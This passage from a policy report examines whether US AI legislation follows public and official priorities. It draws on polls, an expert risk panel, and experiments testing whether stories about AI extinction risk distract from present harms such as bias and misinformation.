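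In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that such funding steered officials towards distant dangers and towards rules, such as licensing, that could protect the leading companies from competitors. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out, and neither does Leading the Future's non-profit.

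Frontier laws remain rare, so if these funders hoped to replace laws on present harms with laws on extinction, they have had little success. They also don't simply serve the companies whose money overlaps with theirs. Encode and the Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts, but Calvin attacked Anthropic's draft bill weeks later. Bores also attacked the bill, a few months after a network funded largely by Anthropic spent $15 million trying to elect him.

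## What surveys and experiments show about public and official priorities

Legislators need votes to keep their jobs, so they might put present harms first because voters do. Many critics of existential risk research assume that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Polls can partly test the first idea, and experiments the second.

### Agreeing with a worry and ranking it

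Polls on AI risk can seem to contradict each other because pollsters ask different kinds of question. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Someone who puts the chance of this at one in a million can truthfully agree that it could happen and still care much more about scam calls.

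Asking people how important something is measures their priorities more directly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), on a poll from September, reports that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most adults in the poll also considered it highly important to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

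Human control was level with jobs at the top, which is evidence against the idea that voters care only about present harms. The results don't show whether voters put loss of control ahead of privacy or misinformation, because neither was among the six goals. Respondents could also call every goal very important, because they didn't have to rank them. They could have understood "human control" in several ways, such as a manager having the final say over hiring software. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the poll said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also brought up the film *Terminator*.

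CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) compares two of the dangers more directly, using YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

The interviews began four days after Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for slower development, which may have influenced the answers. But opinion on the speed of development hardly changed during 2026. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly". In September, after the Hugging Face breach, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Pew's figures include 16% who were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account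 for 99% of respondents. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's, so there is no sign that the summer's incidents raised it.

There is much less evidence for Europe. Axios cites a KPMG survey from early 2023 in which 71% of people across 17 major countries considered AI regulation necessary, but that figure doesn't show which risks they wanted governments to regulate.

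### Whether laws follow voters' priorities

In March 2026, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but job losses are not one of the main subjects of AI law. Hung and colleagues found that federal documents cover socioeconomic and environmental risks relatively little, and new state laws have most often addressed deepfakes and chatbots. Human control is as popular a goal as protecting workers, but no federal statute requires AI developers to maintain it.

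Some laws do match public opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), Americans felt strongly that it was important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text. The EU's labelling rules and many deepfake laws serve that purpose.

Voters also want more regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Politicians may still see little to gain from acting, because neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI.

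Polls taken at one moment can't show whether voters influence politicians or politicians influence voters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used text analysis to measure how often the public and federal policymakers discussed AI in economic, geopolitical or ethical terms. He then tested whether changes in the public's messages came before changes in policymakers' messages.

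Public attention to AI tended to come before policymakers' attention. But public discussion of AI's ethical implications didn't lead policymakers to discuss ethics more. Only public discussion of the economy influenced how much they discussed it. This counts against the idea that lawmakers took up harms such as discrimination because voters demanded it. The method can't prove cause and effect, since a news story could reach the public first and politicians a little later. It also had no separate category for catastrophic risk.

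### What officials said before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Over the two surveys, these shares expected AI to have the following effects between 2025 and 2050:

- more surveillance, 83%;
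- more misinformation, 69%;
- weaker data security, 64%;
- more political polarisation, 59%.

The officials' preferred policies matched these fears. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, and 72% backed rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The officials were least sure about the largest dangers. 26% answered "don't know" about AI's effect on international conflicts, and 24% about its effect on the probability of a great-power war. This fits the theory that uncertainty keeps officials from addressing such dangers.

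Opinion can change quickly, however. Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, including from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Local officials also don't write state or federal law, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

State legislators had similar preferences. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) reports survey answers from 129 of them, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. Privacy legislation had the most support, at 64%, followed by a requirement for companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, at 45%. Only about 2% of those contacted replied, so legislators interested in AI were probably overrepresented.

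Privacy was therefore the subject officials favoured most before ChatGPT, yet it is far from the most common subject of the AI laws that followed. Older privacy laws that already cover AI may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that supporting a law in a survey is much easier than passing one, which takes time and makes enemies.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Privacy and transparency appealed to both parties, but debates about racial discrimination tended to divide them. This division may help explain why broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have failed.

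The 2019 Idaho bill concerned software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Its supporters feared the software could be racially biased. A representative of the state's defence lawyers, who opposed the bill, called such bias "a theoretical potential problem" and said the unfairness of the existing bail system was real. Algorithmic bias is now a standard example of a present harm, but the representative dismissed it in much the same terms that critics now use about extinction. The sponsor dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the bill passed with support from both parties.

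### How experts rank the risks

The expert panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues rated misinformation close to the risks of mass harm. The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They first assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards.

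Dangerous capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. False information came fifth, at 3.44. Neither privacy nor misaligned AI was in the top five.

The order changes when the risks are ranked by their chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts put that chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% for misaligned AI and 12.8% for false information. Misaligned AI has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower average severity, presumably because the experts also thought it more likely to do little harm.

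The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and their choices suggest that an expert in AI risk can worry about both misinformation and weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Deliberate disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared reality (21.6%) were about level with dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

These probabilities look alarming partly because "catastrophic" is defined broadly. It includes more than a million deaths, but also losses of over $100 billion, a global breakdown of trust or a total surveillance state. An expert could therefore call false information potentially catastrophic without expecting it to kill anyone. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

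The choice of experts probably also raised the figures. All of them worked on AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they estimated severity only for risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misaligned AI. These were among the largest drops, which is an argument for legislating on both, although higher initial estimates had more room to fall. Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more than three times as often as misaligned AI, which is a much wider gap than the one between the experts' estimates.

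### The claim that extinction distracts

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

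*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, beginning with the idea that such talk feeds hype and investment in AI. This idea supports the claim only if investment has increased, talk of extinction caused the increase, and the increase made people neglect present harms. The second condition is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. The third is doubtful too, since a company with more money and publicity also has more reason to worry about scandals.

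### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a simpler version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Its three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

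In each experiment, three groups of participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. A fourth group read no news items. The items were real news that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various effects, how likely each effect was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

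The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% standard, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
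|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers for immediate harm are positive, and one of those is significant. The numbers would be negative if reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harm. Reading about extinction may instead have made some people slightly more worried about AI in general.

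The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The drop didn't reappear in June with a larger American sample, but that experiment included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect specific to them. The June P-values are also compatible with a drop among Americans of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about the same, even though extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps people struggle to imagine such a large harm, or perhaps a rating scale that stops at ten is too short to show the difference.

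Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, far fewer than people see in months of news coverage, and measured opinions, not votes or donations. They recruited participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced them by gender and ideology, but did not draw a random sample of either country. The experiments are still good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias, misinformation or job losses.

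### Emails to state legislators

An earlier experiment tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical problem. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who signed up for and attended a webinar.

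LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories interested legislators as much as expert information did. Ethical harm also interested them as much as economic competitiveness, regardless of party. This gives only modest support to the theory that visible victims drive legislation, because if victims' stories were decisive, they should have done better than expert information.

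The experiment also shows that legislators didn't need an economic argument to take an interest in AI. But none of the emails presented AI as an existential risk, so the results don't show whether that subject would have attracted more or less interest than ethics. The researchers sent the emails before December 2021, when few legislators had worked on AI. Clicking on a link also takes far less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

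### Concern and legislative time

A reader can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about fraud, but legislative committees and the lawyers who draft bills have limited time to divide between issues. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

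Bills on catastrophic risk can't have displaced many others in US state legislatures, because there are so few of them. In 2025, MultiState counted fewer than 4 AI safety bills for every 100 deepfake bills. One complicated bill can take more time than several simple ones, but bills on present harms could have displaced far more bills on catastrophic risk than the other way around.

Records of how legislatures spend their time would be a better test. Researchers could count hearing hours, staff assignments and bills on each AI topic before and after a surge of attention to existential risk, such as the one in September 2026, and compare legislatures that meet for a few months a year with those that meet nearly all year. If the topics compete for time, work on present harms should fall most where sessions are short. If that work rises everywhere, concern about extinction is probably drawing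 lawmakers into AI policy more generally.

An experiment could test cause and effect more directly. Researchers could brief a random half of 7,300 legislators on catastrophic AI risk and the other half on a topic unrelated to AI, then count how many in each half sponsored a bill on present harms in the next session. If 10% would normally do so, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 8% would be easy to detect.

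The hard part would be keeping the two halves separate, since legislators talk to their colleagues and often sponsor bills together. Briefing whole legislatures instead would reduce that problem, but with only 50 states, the experiment might detect only a very large effect.
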